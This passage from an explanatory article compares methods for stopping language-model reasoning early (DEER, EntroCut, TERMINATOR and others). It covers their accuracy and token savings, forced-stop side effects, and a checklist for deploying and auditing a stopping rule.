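| Statistical Early Exit | 82.4% | 80.2% | 37.9% | 57.3% |
| DEER | 77.3% | 68.6% | 36.5% | 46.5% |
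| EntroCut | 77.3% | 70.0% | 26.7% | 45.9% |
| Thought Calibration | 66.1% | 30.8% | 29.5% | 49.2% |
| TERMINATOR | 45.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% | 53.1% |

Statistical Early Exit, which tracks signs of uncertainty in the trace, preserved accuracy because it barely shortened the reasoning. The other methods in the table saved more tokens but usually lost accuracy. On factual questions, Qwen3.5-4B was less accurate and used more tokens with DEER or EntroCut than with no reasoning. No method was best across all models and tasks.

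Nguyen and colleagues also give each method a score for efficiency. They take 1,000 accuracy targets, evenly spaced from the accuracy without reasoning up to the oracle's. For each target they find the token cost below which enough right answers have arrived, and compute

score at one target = min(1, oracle's tokens / method's tokens)

or zero if the method never reaches the target. The method's overall score is the average. If the oracle reaches a target at 400 tokens and the method at 1,000, the score there is 0.4. The highest overall score was 0.468. The best scores on mathematics and science ranged from 0.207 to 0.406 across the five models. On programs the best was below 0.15 for four of the five, and on factual questions it was only 0.006 for Qwen3.5-9B.

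The scores are low partly because the oracle's accuracy is inflated, and any target above a method's own accuracy counts as zero. On factual questions, the R1-distilled model scores 49.4% without reasoning and 54.0% with full reasoning, while the oracle reaches 73.0%. Based on these averages, a method that exactly matched the accuracy of full reasoning would miss about four fifths of the targets, however few tokens it used. The scores show that published methods are far from perfect hindsight, but not how far they are from a good fixed budget, which the accuracy tables leave out.

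### Right answers that later go wrong

The R1-distilled Qwen3-8B, like gpt-oss-20b, rarely lost right answers on mathematics and lost them more often elsewhere. After a right answer, 1.4% of its later answers were wrong on AIME 2026, 17.9% on programs and 20.6% on HaluEval. For Gemma 4 E4B, the share was 19.5% on GPQA Diamond. Much of this loss comes from random sampling. The loss beyond chance averaged 1.2 percentage points over the settings that Nguyen and colleagues tested with repeated answers. The largest was 3.6 points, for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA.

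They also read 40 traces closely, with help from GPT-6 Astra. In the traces that kept flipping between right and wrong, they examined 56 reversals. In 23 of these, the forced answer flipped while the written reasoning still favoured the same conclusion, so some apparent changes of mind come from interrupting the model.

For most of the methods, the most common failure was stopping before the model had a reliable answer. Waiting for a stable answer helps with that, but it doesn't stop the model from later changing a right answer to a wrong one. Caldarella and colleagues found that reducing redundant reasoning did not reduce how often right answers turned wrong.

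### Side effects of a forced stop

Inserting an end-of-thinking marker doesn't always end the thinking. Nguyen and colleagues searched the visible answers for thinking tags and for words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually". Nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's answers contained such tags or words after early stops, and the rate rose again for stops near the end of the trace. For Gemma 4 E4B, the rate peaked at about 20% for early stops and then fell almost to zero. For gpt-oss-20b, it was close to zero throughout.

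A word like "actually" can appear in an ordinary explanation, so these rates are rough. Continued reasoning isn't always harmful, and EntroCut relies on it. But the extra text uses more tokens and clutters the answer, and a parser that expects one letter or one number may extract the wrong one.

A correct answer after a forced stop may also have little reasoning behind it. Nguyen and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, score how well the remaining reasoning supported the answer, from 10 to 100. Among correct answers, the shortened reasoning scored lower than full reasoning in 63 of 64 comparisons across four stopping methods, four models and four benchmarks. The drop was about 4 to 17 points on programs and 10 to 32 on TruthfulQA, excluding TERMINATOR, which varied most and had one drop of 73 points.

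A shorter trace contains less support for the answer, and a model that knew the answer at the start may not need any. So the result has little relevance to a service that only returns an answer, but it matters when a person reads the reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer, such as a student following a solution or an engineer reviewing a program.

### How the two studies fit together

Dong and colleagues found that a learned rule can save a useful number of tokens while keeping lost questions within a fixed limit, but Nguyen and colleagues found that published methods often lose a lot of accuracy. These results differ mostly because the studies set thresholds differently. Dong and colleagues chose a threshold for each model and task, using questions from that task. Most of the methods Nguyen and colleagues tested kept one setting across benchmarks. DEER, for example, always stopped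 at a confidence of about 0.95. The two methods that need training learned only from mathematics problems.

That is a milder form of what Dong and colleagues did when they moved certified rules between benchmarks, and the outcome was similar. DEER's average accuracy on mathematics and science with gpt-oss-20b fell by 5.1 points. Accuracy can't fall by more than the share of lost questions, so DEER lost at least 5.1% of them. A 5% limit would have ruled out that threshold.

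The two studies also agree that rules with a single signal did poorly and that stopping early worked best on mathematics. Zhou and colleagues got similar results when they replayed 44 versions of fixed cut-offs and published stopping rules on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. None raised accuracy while using fewer tokens. They added 48 tokens to the count for every check, which is harsh on rules that check often but doesn't affect accuracy. On mathematics at least, the reason to stop early is to save tokens.

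Both studies cover only open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show what happens with the strongest commercial models. Neither tests agents on long tasks, where an agent that stops thinking early may open the wrong file and run into the resulting problem twenty steps later. They also don't test long written answers, apart from programs in the audit. Dong and colleagues tried one task that asks for sorted lists of words, but left it out of the main comparison because 24% of the checks reached the 48-token limit.

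### Deploy the rule and keep checking it

1. **Collect questions from real traffic, with answers.** Keep separate sets for training, calibration and a final test. A few hundred calibration questions give noticeably larger savings than the bare minimum for certification.

2. **Record one full trace per question**, with provisional answers at many lengths. Decide whether the result of full reasoning is the model's own visible answer or a forced one, because that choice can change the winner.

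3. **Set the permitted loss and the price of re-sent text before looking at any results.** For an API that charges the full input price, start by assuming that a fixed budget will win.

4. **Certify a fixed budget first**, on a fine grid of lengths. Then certify a learned rule on the same questions and compare the cost on the final test set. If the difference is a few points, a new set of traces could reverse it, and the fixed budget is easier to run.

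5. **Add the cheap alternatives to the test**, such as a lower effort level, a smaller model or a retrained version of the same model.

6. **Read a sample of the forced answers.** Check whether the model went on reasoning, whether the software picked out the right answer, and whether the remaining text supports it. Where a mistake is expensive, keep full reasoning available.

7. **Audit on a schedule.** Ordinary logs don't show lost questions, so run both the deployed method and full reasoning on a fresh labelled sample, and recalibrate if the lost share exceeds the limit. With 250 questions and a 5% limit, that means 13 or more losses. A method that truly loses 3% would set off this alarm about 4% of the time, and one that loses 8% about 97% of the time.

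8. **Watch for longer reasoning between audits.** Dong and colleagues didn't test a way to detect a change of traffic, but most of their failures came from moves to tasks with longer traces. A growing share of questions that hit the cap is therefore a sensible warning, and it needs no labels. Recalibrate after any change to the model or the sampling settings as well.
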